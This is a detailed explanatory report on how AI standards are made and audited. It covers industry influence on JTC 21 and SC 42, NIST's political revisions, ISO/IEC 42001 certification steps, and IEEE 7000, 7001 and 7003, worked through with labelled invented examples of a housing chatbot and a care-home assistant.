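The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, initially wrote in a letter of 30 April that important issues remained (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). The court had not decided whether the public interest might also require releasing agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

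Anjinho found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November, according to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. She also encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions.

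The decision clears the Commission's conduct but does not establish that JTC 21 is balanced. Suggestions to the Commission do not require CEN or CENELEC to name anyone's employer.

### The case for having industry in the room

The European Commission defends industry's role mainly by arguing that standards need people who know the systems. An outsider might write a chatbot test that no laboratory can repeat, or one that a developer can pass by training the chatbot on the questions. Companies are also the main users of the standards. The Commission refused to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21 because those rules would exclude companies that provide AI systems.

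This is a good reason to include engineers from industry, but a weaker reason to give them a majority, and it does not justify keeping their employers secret. IEEE's disclosure rule for its individual working groups shows that a group can be open about its members' employers and still have technical expertise.

Groups from outside large companies have also gained influence out of proportion to their numbers. Small Business Standards convenes the JTC 21 working group that handles risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. Small Business Standards is independent of the large technology companies but not of business in general, and some small businesses sell AI.

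In January 2026 CEN and CENELEC also reached an agreement with the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, which advises EU institutions and governments on rights. The agency can supply legal knowledge that few engineers have. But such an agreement gives it no vote, because the national standards bodies approve the text.

Public officials also check JTC 21's work. Seven Commission officials were registered as observers in the committee in early 2026. In February 2025, a dozen officials reviewed all its draft standards and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. An ISO standard that nobody proposes for use under EU law does not go through this review.

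Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, think such checks are not enough for politically contested subjects. Under their proposal, described in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, the standards bodies would remain in charge of compatibility between products and minimum levels of health and safety. The Commission would preside over drafting where a provider's interests conflict directly with other people's. This would make a public authority answerable for the result, but it would also expose the text more directly to politics, as NIST's experience shows.

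### NIST and the government of the day

NIST belongs to the Commerce Department and does not put its texts to a vote, so an administration that dislikes a passage can order it removed without persuading a committee.

In July 2025, the White House's *AI Action Plan* instructed the Commerce Department, through NIST, to revise the AI RMF and eliminate references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The plan did not itself change the framework, since only NIST can do that by issuing a new text.

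The instruction clearly covers one group of outcomes in the 2023 edition, which gives priority to workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in managing AI risks and calls for a diverse team to inform decisions. If NIST deletes this group, an auditor can no longer cite the current framework as grounds for asking whether a hiring tool's developers included anyone with a disability.

The same edition asks organisations to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. The plan's list mentions neither, so an auditor could still use that outcome after a narrow revision. NIST could keep another outcome, on the environmental impact of AI models, if it reads "climate change" literally, or remove it if it reads the term broadly. An audit report that relies on the framework should therefore give the edition and quote the outcome in full.

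In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed NIST's US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and described it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI. The new name did not remove any criteria from published documents. The new role matters more, because a centre that depends on companies' cooperation may find it harder to publish results they dislike.

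In September 2026 Executive Order 14434 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal documents, and NIST now abbreviates the centre's name as CAISSI. The order did not change what an organisation must do to meet a criterion. The new term's definition closely follows the one Congress adopted for artificial intelligence in 2020, so an audit contract that cites both older and newer NIST documents should state that the two terms mean the same thing.

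Political influence at NIST is at least easy to trace, because anyone can find out who ordered the revision of the AI RMF and what they wanted removed. If a company had a sentence removed from an SC 42 draft, an outsider would struggle to find out that the sentence had ever existed. But the company would need other members to agree to the removal, whereas the White House only had to give an instruction.

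### How to judge the independence of one standard

An auditor can work through these steps in an afternoon if the records are available. Any gaps belong in the audit report.

1. Find out who held the pen. The editor, the convenor of the working group and the committee's chair matter more than most other members, so start with their employers.
2. Group the other participants by who pays them, not by country. Count consultants separately and work out industry's share both with and without them.
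3. Separate those who could vote from those who could only comment, and check whether anyone spoke for the people the system affects.
4. Look up in the comment record what those people asked for and whether the drafters accepted it.
5. Read the definitions and the verbs. Check whether "risk" means risk to the company or to other people, and whether the important passages contain "shall" or "should".
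6. For a government document, compare the current edition with the previous one and find out who ordered any deletions.
7. Check whether the company under audit helped to write the standard.

ISO/IEC 42001 had an editor from Microsoft. National bodies approved the text, but SC 42 has no public membership list that would show industry's share. The standard contains requirements that a company can fail, though its concept of risk centres on the organisation. An auditor who uses it to assess a small hiring-software firm could fairly say that the standard is independent of the company but that its independence from the AI industry has not been established. If the company were Microsoft, the auditor would also have to qualify the claim that the standard is independent of the company.

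## Auditing an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, not for how well an AI system must work. An auditor who uses it therefore examines a company's policies, decisions and records rather than its chatbot's answers. ISO/IEC (2023) intended it for organisations of any size that provide or use AI, so both the supplier of the housing chatbot and the housing office that bought it could seek certification. In March 2026, CEN adopted the text unchanged as a European standard. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* is a separate European draft on quality management, with an annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001.

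### What the seven clauses require

The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 are in clauses 4 to 10. Standards for managing quality or information security use the same clause numbers and titles, so a company that already follows one can extend its management system to AI.

| Clause | What the organisation must do | What the chatbot supplier might show an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Determine its role for each AI system, whose needs it will address and where the management system begins and ends | A scope statement, and a list of interested parties that includes tenants |
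| 5. Leadership | Have top management issue an AI policy, assign responsibilities and provide resources | The policy, and minutes of the meeting that approved the budget |
| 6. Planning | Set risk criteria and objectives, and define how it will assess and treat risks | A risk register with a reason for each decision |
| 7. Support | Provide competent people and keep documents under control | Training records for the staff who check answers in Somali |
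| 8. Operation | Carry out the planned assessments and controls | Completed assessments for the version now in use |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, audit itself and have managers review the findings | An internal audit report and the managers' response |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and remove their causes | A record of why a wrong answer about rent support got through, and what changed |

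Clause 6 largely determines how demanding the audit will be. The organisation must set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, but the standard does not set the threshold. A note in ISO/IEC (2023) leaves the organisation to "adopt a vision of risk adapted to its context". The organisation then compares each risk with its criteria and decides how to treat it, and designated managers approve any remaining risk.

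This clause partly supports the European Commission's criticism of the standard. The organisation has to identify risks that help or hinder its own AI objectives, which puts the organisation at the centre. But it must then assess the potential consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself. An auditor can therefore fail a supplier that never considered how a wrong answer could harm a tenant. If the supplier considered that harm and accepted the risk, the auditor has little ground for failing it unless a law or contract sets a limit.

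### The controls and the statement of applicability

A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as a rule that two people must approve each new version of a chatbot. Annex A of the standard contains 38 controls under nine objectives, according to Mohandas's overview for Women in CyberSecurity. RiskProfs lists the nine areas as AI policies, responsibilities, resources, impact assessments, system development, data governance, transparency, responsible use and relationships with third parties.

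An organisation chooses the controls it needs to address its risks, then compares them with Annex A to check that it has not missed any necessary ones. It does not have to apply all 38 controls in Annex A, and it can add its own. Annex B gives guidance on implementing each control, which the organisation must consider but need not follow.

The outcome is a statement of applicability, a document that lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion or exclusion. The organisation can exclude a control because its own risk assessment found no need for it, provided no outside requirement demands it. Part of the chatbot supplier's statement might look like this:

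| Control area | Applied? | Supplier's reason | What the auditor would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Yes | Wrong answers can cost tenants money | Whether an assessment exists for each version in use |
| Data | Yes | The chatbot learns from the housing office's letters | Where the letters came from and who checked them |
| Third parties | No | "We build everything ourselves" | Contracts and invoices |

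The last exclusion would not survive if the invoices showed that the chatbot runs on another company's language model.

Two certified companies may have applied quite different controls, so a buyer comparing them needs both companies' statements of applicability. The standard requires the necessary controls to be available to interested parties "as appropriate", which leaves a company some discretion to refuse. A buyer such as a housing office can avoid this by making access to the statement a condition of the contract.

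### From application to renewal

Certifiers of AI management systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006. India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB) checks certifiers against both standards. Its checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), reproduces many of their clauses. The case below follows those rules, but the supplier, dates and findings are invented.

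In January 2026 the supplier applies for certification and proposes a scope covering the development and support of its housing chatbot at one office. The certifier must make sure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. If the supplier also sells a hiring tool and leaves it out, the certificate can still be valid, but it will not cover that tool.

The certifier uses an annex to ISO/IEC 42006 to calculate how long the audit will take, and may not shorten the total. It also asks whether the supplier will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the auditors need that material, the audit cannot start until the supplier arranges access.

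Stage 1, in February, is mainly a document review. The auditors read the AI policy, risk assessment and statement of applicability to learn how the supplier designed its system and whether it is ready for the full audit. They report any weaknesses that could count as failures later and give the supplier time to deal with them. If the weaknesses are serious, the certifier may postpone or cancel stage 2.

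Stage 2 takes place at the supplier's office in April, on dates both sides have agreed. Auditors may do some of the work remotely if the certifier has analysed the risks of doing so. They interview staff, watch them work and examine a sample of records to find out whether the system works in practice and whether the supplier "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures".

When auditors find that the supplier has not met a requirement (a nonconformity), they must cite the requirement and the evidence. They may not suggest a cause or a solution. A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise.

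| What the auditors find | Grade | What must happen before certification |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier released the Somali version without the impact assessment that its own procedure requires, and its internal audit missed this | Major | The supplier corrects the problem and its cause, and the certifier verifies that the correction worked |
| Two of 30 sampled incident records have no closing date | Minor | The certifier accepts the supplier's plan for correcting them |
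| The chatbot gets 11% of Somali test questions wrong, but the supplier's own limit is 15% | None | Nothing |

The auditors could still ask how the supplier arrived at 15%. They could record a nonconformity against the risk assessment if nobody had considered tenants who might lose rent support, but they could not replace the 15% with a limit of their own.

The certifier has six months from the last day of stage 2 to verify that the supplier has corrected the major nonconformity. If it can't verify this in time, it must repeat stage 2 before recommending certification. People who took no part in the audit make the final decision on certification.

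A certificate granted on 1 June 2026 lasts three years. The first surveillance audit must take place by 1 June 2027 and the second in 2028. These audits need not cover the whole management system, but they always review earlier nonconformities, complaints, changes and how the supplier advertises its certificate. A recertification audit then examines the entire system, early enough for a new decision before the certificate expires in 2029.

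The certifier must suspend the certificate if the supplier seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, or refuses an audit. Suspension normally lasts no more than six months. If the supplier has not solved the problem by the certifier's deadline, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope.

Tenants can also complain to the certifier, which must consider what the complaint shows about the supplier's management system and may audit the supplier at short notice. Tenants will not normally see the audit report, because certifiers must keep most information about their clients confidential. The certifier decides together with the supplier and the complainant whether to publish the outcome.

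### Auditing one control: the impact assessment

An AI impact assessment is a documented process for identifying and addressing a system's possible effects on people and society. ISOQAR's *Gap Analysis ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Controls* (2025), a checklist from a certification body, explains that under control A.5.2 organisations should consider effects on people's legal status, well-being and human rights, and take account of the system's purpose, its complexity and the sensitivity of its data. Clause 6 separately requires a process for these assessments, so a company still needs one even if it excludes the control.

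ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives guidance on how to carry out an assessment and what to record. It includes an annex on use with ISO/IEC 42001, a list of types of harm and benefit, and an example template (ISO/IEC, 2025). An auditor of the housing chatbot could use its headings to plan the questions.

| Auditor's question | Evidence to ask for | Related topic in ISO/IEC 42005 |
|---|---|---|
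| When must the supplier do an assessment, and who approves it? | The written procedure, and approvals dated before release | Timing, responsibilities and approval |
| Which uses need extra care? | The rule that classes advice on rent support as sensitive | Thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses |
| Where will people use the system, and in which languages? | A list of languages, with test results for each | Deployment environment |
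| Whom could it harm? | Notes of interviews with tenants and housing advisers | Directly affected interested parties |
| What could go wrong? | Examples of wrong answers, and of questions the chatbot should not handle | Failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse |
| What did the supplier do about it? | Records showing that the chatbot passes difficult cases to a Somali-speaking adviser | Measures to address harms and benefits |
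| Did it look again after a change? | A new assessment from when it replaced the language model | Monitoring and review |

Even a well-written assessment can be worthless if nobody acted on it, so the auditor should also work backwards from a real incident, such as a tenant losing a month's rent support after a wrong answer. The auditor can check whether the assessment covered that kind of error, whether the planned safeguard was running that day, and whether anyone revised the assessment afterwards. Under ISO/IEC 42006, every audit team must have the combined skills to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the relevant part of the management system.

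Because ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance, a supplier can use another method instead of its template. An auditor can record a nonconformity if there is no assessment or if the supplier did not follow its own procedure, but not simply because the assessment lacks a heading from ISO/IEC 42005. An organisation can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001 but not to ISO/IEC 42005.

### Who may certify

ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers a certifier's whole operation, including staff competence, audits and the handling of appeals. Its impartiality rules bar a certifier from advising organisations on management systems and from letting a consultancy carry out its audits. If a consultancy with ties to the certifier has advised a client, the recognised safeguard is for the certifier to wait two years before certifying that client. However, the client still pays the certifier's fees, which gives the certifier a commercial reason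 to keep the client happy.

ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) tightens these rules for AI. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "assessment". It may teach public courses if it gives only general information. It may not outsource the certification audits at all.

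The standard also sets minimum experience for auditors:

- They need an education equivalent to university level and at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, plus at least one year related to AI.
- They must have completed at least 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems.
- Within the previous five years, they must have spent at least ten days auditing management systems or taken part in at least three such audits.
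- A team leader needs experience of at least three audits against ISO/IEC 42001. During a transition period of up to two years after 2025, three audits of information security management can count instead.

One year of AI-related work is not much preparation for judging whether a supplier tested a language model properly. The rules partly make up for this by requiring the team as a whole to understand the client's technology and business, and the certifier can add technical experts, who work alongside an auditor. But under the transition rule, a team in 2026 could have a leader who had never audited an AI management system before.

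Accreditation bodies check whether certifiers follow these rules. On NABCB's form, the certifier lists which of its own documents meets each clause, and NABCB's assessors mark each entry "yes" or "no" and add comments. Accreditation therefore starts with a document review, much as certification does. Assessors can also watch auditors at work on a client's premises. Not all of these rules are settled in Europe yet, as CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026) was open for public comment from August to October 2026.

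### How to check a certificate

A company's announcement usually leaves out details that a buyer needs, so the certificate is more useful. The following checks should take less than an hour.

1. Read the scope on the certificate. Check that it covers the product, the office and the activity in question, since a company may have certified its development of AI but not its own use of AI in hiring.
2. Note the edition of the standard, the expiry date and the version of the statement of applicability. Ask the company for that version.
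3. Look up the certificate in the certifier's directory, or ask the certifier. On request, it must normally provide the certificate's status and scope, though it can restrict access in exceptional cases, for example for security.
4. Find the certifier on the accreditation body's own website. Its accreditation must cover ISO/IEC 42001, because a certifier may hold accreditation for information security alone.

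For example, the AI developer Anthropic announced on 13 January 2025 that it had obtained accredited certification for its AI management system (Anthropic, 2025). The certifier, Schellman, was accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB). The announcement did not say which products or offices the certificate covered. Anthropic put the certificate, which should state the exact scope, in its online Trust Center.

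Other public pages narrow the scope only a little. Anthropic lists the certification on a help page about commercial products such as Claude for Work and its API. The page refers users of consumer plans elsewhere, so someone with a free account should not assume that the certificate covers it. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) confirms that the registry has an ISO/IEC 42001 entry for the company but gives no scope. A careful buyer would therefore quote the scope from the certificate or ask Schellman for it.

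Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory* is searchable by company, certificate number and standard. Schellman says it follows ISO/IEC 17021-1 and has an independent committee to safeguard its impartiality. Schellman granted Anthropic's certificate about six months before the publication of ISO/IEC 42006, which sets specific rules on AI auditors' experience. On the normal three-year cycle, the certificate would expire around January 2028.

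Microsoft was more specific, announcing in March 2025 that Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat had "attained" certification (Bell, 2025, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*). An ISO/IEC 42001 audit examines how the company manages these products, though the wording could suggest that the products themselves had passed a test. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also used Schellman and refers readers to its certificate for the list of services in scope.

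By 2026 the certified companies also included Snowflake, ServiceNow and KPMG Australia, according to Anaplan, a business software company. Anaplan called the list short compared with the number of companies releasing AI features, but it was promoting its own certification and so had a reason to make certificates seem rare. Readers also can't tell from companies' own pages how many applicants failed or gave up, because only successful applicants make announcements.

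### What the certificate means

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that the organisation runs a largely self-defined system for managing AI risks, but not that a given model is accurate, fair or safe.

A company largely defines its own management system, but the standard fixes some of it. The company must have risk assessments, internal audits and a process for correcting failures, and the certifier must check that the risk assessment adequately reflects the company's activities. The company chooses its objectives and most of its controls, and decides how much risk it will accept. The auditors see only a sample of the evidence, and their report must say so.

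The certification rules limit what a certificate can be taken to mean. Each certificate must state that it does not authorise the company to label products, processes or services. The company may not put the certifier's mark on a product or its packaging, or imply that the certifier has approved the product. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also states that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

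A reader could easily infer more from Anthropic's announcement of its certification than the certificate establishes. The announcement fairly described the certificate as independent validation that the company had a framework for identifying, assessing and reducing risks. It then listed "rigorous testing and monitoring" among the key elements. An auditor can confirm that a company tests its systems and follows its own procedures, but ISO/IEC 42001 does not define how much testing is rigorous.

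Defenders of management standards reply that no product test stays valid for long without a management system. ISO/IEC 42001 notes in its introduction that some AI systems keep learning and change their behaviour during use. Even a chatbot that does not learn may behave differently after its supplier replaces the language model or the housing office changes its rules on rent support. If the supplier replaced the model in April, a laboratory test from March would no longer describe the chatbot in use. Somebody has to notice the change, order a new test and stop the release if the chatbot fails.

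This is a good reason to require a management system as well as a product test, but neither can replace the other. A supplier with an error limit of 15% could retest its chatbot after every change, keep perfect records and still give Somali-speaking tenants poor advice. Only research on companies' conduct can show whether certified companies behave better than others.

### Standards for the product itself

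SC 42 has also written documents about the quality of AI systems. The most directly relevant is ISO/IEC TS 25058, a Technical Specification from January 2024 on evaluating quality. It follows the quality model in ISO/IEC 25059 and covers properties such as correctness, robustness, transparency and freedom from risk.

Following some of the advice in ISO/IEC (2024) would have exposed the chatbot's problem with Somali. ISO/IEC recommended that developers test a system on data that reflects actual operating conditions, and on data from known groups to detect bias. Where a system replaces experts' judgement, it suggested having a panel of experts review the results. It also advised developers to keep checking the system's correctness once it is in use.

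However, all of this is guidance. The document omits exact measurements and thresholds by design because these vary from system to system. It therefore contains no test that a chatbot could fail, and nobody can meaningfully certify a product against it alone. ISO and IEC have marked it for revision, so citations should specify the 2024 edition.

| Document | What it covers | Can a product be certified against it alone? |
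|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Names the properties that make up an AI system's quality | No, because it does not set pass marks for them |
| ISO/IEC TS 25058 | How to evaluate those properties | No, because it is guidance |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | How to measure the performance of systems that sort things into classes | No, though a tester can report having used its methods |
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series | How to plan, carry out and document software tests | No, though a test team can claim to have followed its process |

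A city could still build a product certification scheme from these documents. It would turn the relevant advice into requirements and add thresholds, such as a maximum error rate of 5% in each language. It could then appoint a certifier that works under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products. According to ISO/IEC (2025), an audit under ISO/IEC 42006 can form part of such a scheme, so the supplier would not need to prove twice that its management system works.

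ISO and IEC are preparing guidance for people who design these schemes. The draft, ISO/IEC DIS 42007, comes from a joint group of SC 42 and ISO's committee on conformity assessment. In its notice *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), the German standards body DIN gave the public until 3 November 2026 to comment.

The draft of ISO/IEC 42007 does not define how to describe the AI system under assessment, so BSI, the British standards body, published a proposal for a further standard. For the housing chatbot, a scheme would have to specify whether a certificate covers only the language model or also the database of housing rules and the adviser who takes over difficult cases. Otherwise two certifiers could test different things and issue certificates that look the same.

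## Auditing design choices and transparency against IEEE standards

ISO/IEC 42001 largely leaves a company to decide which harms are acceptable. Three IEEE standards cover in more detail how a company makes such decisions and what it must tell people about the product. IEEE 7000 describes a process for building values into a design, IEEE 7001 defines levels for grading a system's transparency, and IEEE 7003 deals with bias. IEEE also certifies products through CertifAIEd, but the scheme uses its own criteria, so its mark does not show that a product meets any of the three standards.

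### Where the 7000 series came from

The series grew out of an IEEE initiative on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems. The initiative's first major result was *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of principles that IEEE published in 2016 and revised in 2019. More than 100 experts on AI and ethics contributed to the first version, according to *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025). An auditor cannot do much with a principle such as "be transparent", so IEEE started projects to turn the principles into standards.

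| Document | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7000-2021 | Ethical values in system design | Published in September 2021 |
| IEEE 7001-2021 | Transparency of autonomous systems | Published in March 2022 |
| IEEE 7003-2024 | Algorithmic bias | Published |
| IEEE 7010 | Effects on human well-being | Published in 2020 as a recommended practice |
| IEEE P8000 | Assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy | In preparation |

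The last project, P8000, starts from an existing joint specification, which IEEE and its partners gave to the project's working group, according to Silicon Canals' *IEEE Standards Association Announces Joint Specification V1.0*. Older lists of the series include other P-numbered projects, but authorisations can lapse, so an auditor should check a project's current status before citing it.

According to an article in Technology and Society, IEEE 7000 went through three ballots and more than a thousand comments before IEEE approved its seventh draft. ISO and IEC adopted it in November 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000 (ISO, 2022), so a contract that cites either number refers to the same process. The IEEE Standards Association (2021) offers the IEEE edition for free, which makes it easier for a residents' group or a journalist to check an audit against the text.

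### From a value to a requirement

IEEE 7000 has four main processes: exploring the context of use, eliciting and ranking values, identifying ethical value requirements, and designing the system around the risks to those values. A fifth process, for transparency, covers what the organisation tells the people concerned. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) calls the overall approach value-based engineering.

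The team first describes what the system will do, where and for whom. It then identifies the people the system affects, including those who never use it, and asks them or their representatives what matters to them. *The Power of Ethics* (Bednar and Spiekermann, 2023) explains that value-based engineering draws on three ethical theories at this point. Bednar turned each theory into a question. The questions cover harms and benefits (utilitarianism), long-term effects on people's character (virtue ethics) and the moral rules that the product could affect (duty ethics).

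The team then ranks the values and turns each important one into ethical value requirements, which state what the system or organisation must do to respect it. Engineers translate these into technical features and safeguards. A file called the value register links the steps. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2022), it records whether tests confirmed that the value-based features worked and how the team ranked them against other features. If a problem appears after launch, a register entry can trigger a new analysis.

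Suppose a company is developing a voice assistant for a care home. It reminds residents to take medicine or go to the toilet, and it calls staff when they need help. The records for one value, dignity, might look like this (the example is invented):

| Step | What the company records | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Context of use | Devices in 40 bedrooms and two shared lounges | Whether the description matches the building |
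| People affected | Residents, care workers, relatives and visitors | Whether residents or their advocates took part, or only managers |
| Eliciting values | A resident says that hearing "time to change your pad" in the lounge would be humiliating | Interview notes, including concerns the team rejected |
| Ranking | Dignity comes before saving staff time | Who approved the ranking, and their reasons |
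| Ethical value requirement | The assistant shall not reveal a resident's intimate care needs to other residents or visitors | Whether the requirement covers the concern the resident raised |
| Design | In lounges, the assistant shall send these reminders only to a care worker's handset | The software settings, and tests in both lounges |

The auditor can now check a concrete statement instead of "respects dignity". Suppose the company runs 200 trials in the lounges and the assistant never speaks an intimate reminder aloud. If the trials are independent and resemble normal use, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, with 50 such reminders a day, the assistant could humiliate someone on most days. The auditor should therefore also check whether the software can send these reminders to a lounge loudspeaker at all.

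Bedrooms are harder because a resident may have visitors. The engineers might propose a camera to detect whether the resident is alone, but a camera in a bedroom could harm dignity more than an occasional spoken reminder would. A vibrating wristband would avoid both problems for residents willing to wear one. The team should record in the register which options it considered and why it chose one, since a later engineer might otherwise add the camera as an improvement.

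An auditor can fail a company for a missing link in this chain, such as a value that residents ranked highly but that has no corresponding requirement and no explanation why. In *AI Watch*, Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, assessed IEEE's documents against the proposed AI Act. They judged compliance with IEEE 7000 straightforward to verify because the standard specifies the necessary evidence in detail, but noted that it mainly covers the early stages, up to development. An auditor who wants to know whether the care home still follows the design two years later also needs other criteria, such as the monitoring requirements of ISO/IEC 42001.

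### What the case studies show

The best-known published case is a telemedicine start-up that planned to launch its service in Austria. In *A Telemedicine Case Study for the early phases of Value based Engineering*, Spiekermann-Hoff, Winkler and Bednar (2019) describe the start-up's work with their institute at the Vienna University of Economics and Business from mid-2018 to early 2019. The study covers the operational concept, the business context and the values that emerged from the early design phase.

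This is weak evidence that the method improves products. The work took place more than two years before IEEE finished the standard, and it stopped at the early phases, so it cannot show whether patients got a better service. The researchers had also helped to develop the method they were studying.

Bednar compared the three ethical questions with an ordinary product roadmap, which covers the target group, the market and the competition. The test products were a smart teddy bear, an app for bicycle couriers and a platform that connects patients with specialists. She measured how many ideas participants had, how varied and original they were, and whether they considered adverse effects and the people concerned. This comparison can show whether the questions help people notice problems, but a company could notice a problem and still ship the product unchanged. To find out whether the method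 changes products, researchers would have to follow several teams, some using IEEE 7000 and some not, until their products were in use.

### A faithful process with a bad choice of values

The care home's managers could consult everyone, rank staff time above dignity, record their reasons and have the assistant announce toilet visits in the lounge. If they broke no law, they might still have followed IEEE 7000 faithfully. Soler Garrido and colleagues made the more general point that the standard is neutral about which values a design should reflect and does not cover whether the chosen values are good. It requires organisations to prioritise legal requirements, so a company cannot rank convenience above discrimination law, but the law does not cover many things that matter to people in a care home.

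*Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) adds that the 7000 series centres on developers and is voluntary, which may limit its effect on problems that go beyond one company. It contrasts the series with a framework that applies a fixed set of values at every stage. A fixed list would stop the managers from dropping dignity, but Spiekermann argues that working through lists of values is not enough to make a system ethical. For example, a team with "privacy" on its list might encrypt every recording but overlook the lounge loudspeaker.

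The main reply to the objection is that the process leaves a record others can contest. The managers could no longer say that nobody had thought of dignity, because the register would show that residents raised it and who overruled them. A residents' council or a regulator could then challenge the decision itself.

This reply works only if those people can see the record. IEEE 7000 requires communication with them, but that could mean a summary instead of the full register. A buyer can solve this with a contract that lets residents' representatives read the register and requires the company to answer their objections. Without such access, traceability mostly helps the auditor, whose job under IEEE 7000 is to check the process, not to choose the values.

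### Scoring transparency with IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001 takes a different approach. An auditor who uses it examines the system and its documentation and assigns a level of transparency from 0 (none) to 5, separately for each of five groups:

- users
- the general public and bystanders
- safety certifiers
- accident investigators
- lawyers and expert witnesses

Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) explain in *IEEE P7001*, their paper on the draft standard, that these groups need different information. A resident wants to know why the assistant woke her at five in the morning, while an investigator needs a precise record of what it heard and did. Each level in the draft describes a feature, and the auditor decides whether the system demonstrably has it.

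The table below applies the draft's levels for accident investigators to the care-home assistant. It uses the short form of the levels that Winfield and colleagues gave for robots. An actual audit would need the full wording of the published edition.

| Level | What the system must have | Does the assistant have it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A device that records the surrounding situation before and during an accident, for playback | Yes |
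| 2 | A log of sensor inputs, user commands and the system's actions, with dates and times | Yes |
| 3 | A log in an open or industry-standard format that also records high-level decisions | Partly: it records decisions, but in the supplier's own format |
| 4 | A log that also records the reasons for those decisions | Yes |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators to visualise the log | No |

The assistant scores 2. Levels for this group are cumulative, so the reasons it logs do not count until the supplier changes the format. The format matters because an investigator who needs the supplier's help to open the file depends on the company under investigation.

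For users, the draft's levels are not cumulative. Level 1 is a manual that explains how the robot behaves in different circumstances, and level 2 is an interactive version. At level 3 the robot can answer "why did you just do that?", and at level 4 it can answer "what would you do if...?" The draft did not define level 5 for users.

In 2021, levels 3 and 4 were beyond the state of the art in robotics. An assistant built on a language model can now easily give a fluent answer to either question, but the answer may be wrong. The draft defines transparency as information that is honest and relevant to the causes of what the system did. An auditor should therefore compare a sample of the assistant's explanations with its logs before awarding level 3. If the assistant says it woke the resident for her medicine, but the log shows that it misheard a cough as a request, the explanation does not count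 toward level 3.

Winfield and colleagues also scored RoboTED, an imaginary robot teddy bear with cameras for eyes and an internet-based chatbot. It reached level 2 for every group except the general public, where it reached level 1 because it says it is a robot when it wakes. Its level for accident investigators depended on a data recorder, which an earlier ethical risk assessment had recommended adding.

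A system complies with the P7001 draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group. A toy with a decent manual would comply even if nobody could investigate an accident involving it. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider it misleading to say only that a system complies with P7001, and want assessors to report the level for each group along with the evidence. A buyer should reject any certificate that omits the levels or the evidence.

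The standard also does not specify which level is high enough. Winfield and colleagues suggest deciding this through an ethical risk assessment. In their second example, a company designing a hospital vacuum cleaner sets a target level for each group before it starts and explains why it does not need higher ones. For example, it leaves out the "why" function because the cleaner has few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds. An auditor can check these reasons as well as the features.

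More transparency can create risks. A care-home device that reaches level 1 for accident investigators may record private conversations, and attackers can use a detailed log. Explanations can also make people trust a system too much. The care-home company would need to limit who can open the recordings and how long it keeps them, and it could sensibly record that decision in the IEEE 7000 register.

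### Bias under IEEE 7003

IEEE 7003-2024 sets out how to look for harmful bias in an algorithmic system and deal with it throughout the system's life. The JRC reviewed a draft from January 2022, when some sections were unfinished, so the published edition may differ in detail. The draft covered four main tasks:

- identifying the people whom bias could affect, and the settings in which they will encounter the system
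- examining the data, including features that stand in for a protected characteristic, as a postcode can for ethnicity
- choosing measures of bias and justifying them in light of the system's purpose
- recording the remaining bias, and checking whether performance drifts once the system is in use

The care-home assistant might understand most residents but not those whose speech is slurred after a stroke. Under the draft, the company would have to identify this group, test the assistant with them and explain any difference in performance it left in place. The auditor could fail a company that never checked for such groups. Soler Garrido and colleagues wanted the draft to say more about how to tell justified from unjustified bias and how to choose measures and thresholds, so the auditor may have to take a numerical limit from a law or contract.

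### What a CertifAIEd mark covers

Unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, CertifAIEd assesses a specific product, service or system. It has four sets of criteria: transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. An assessment may use some or all of them, depending on the risks.

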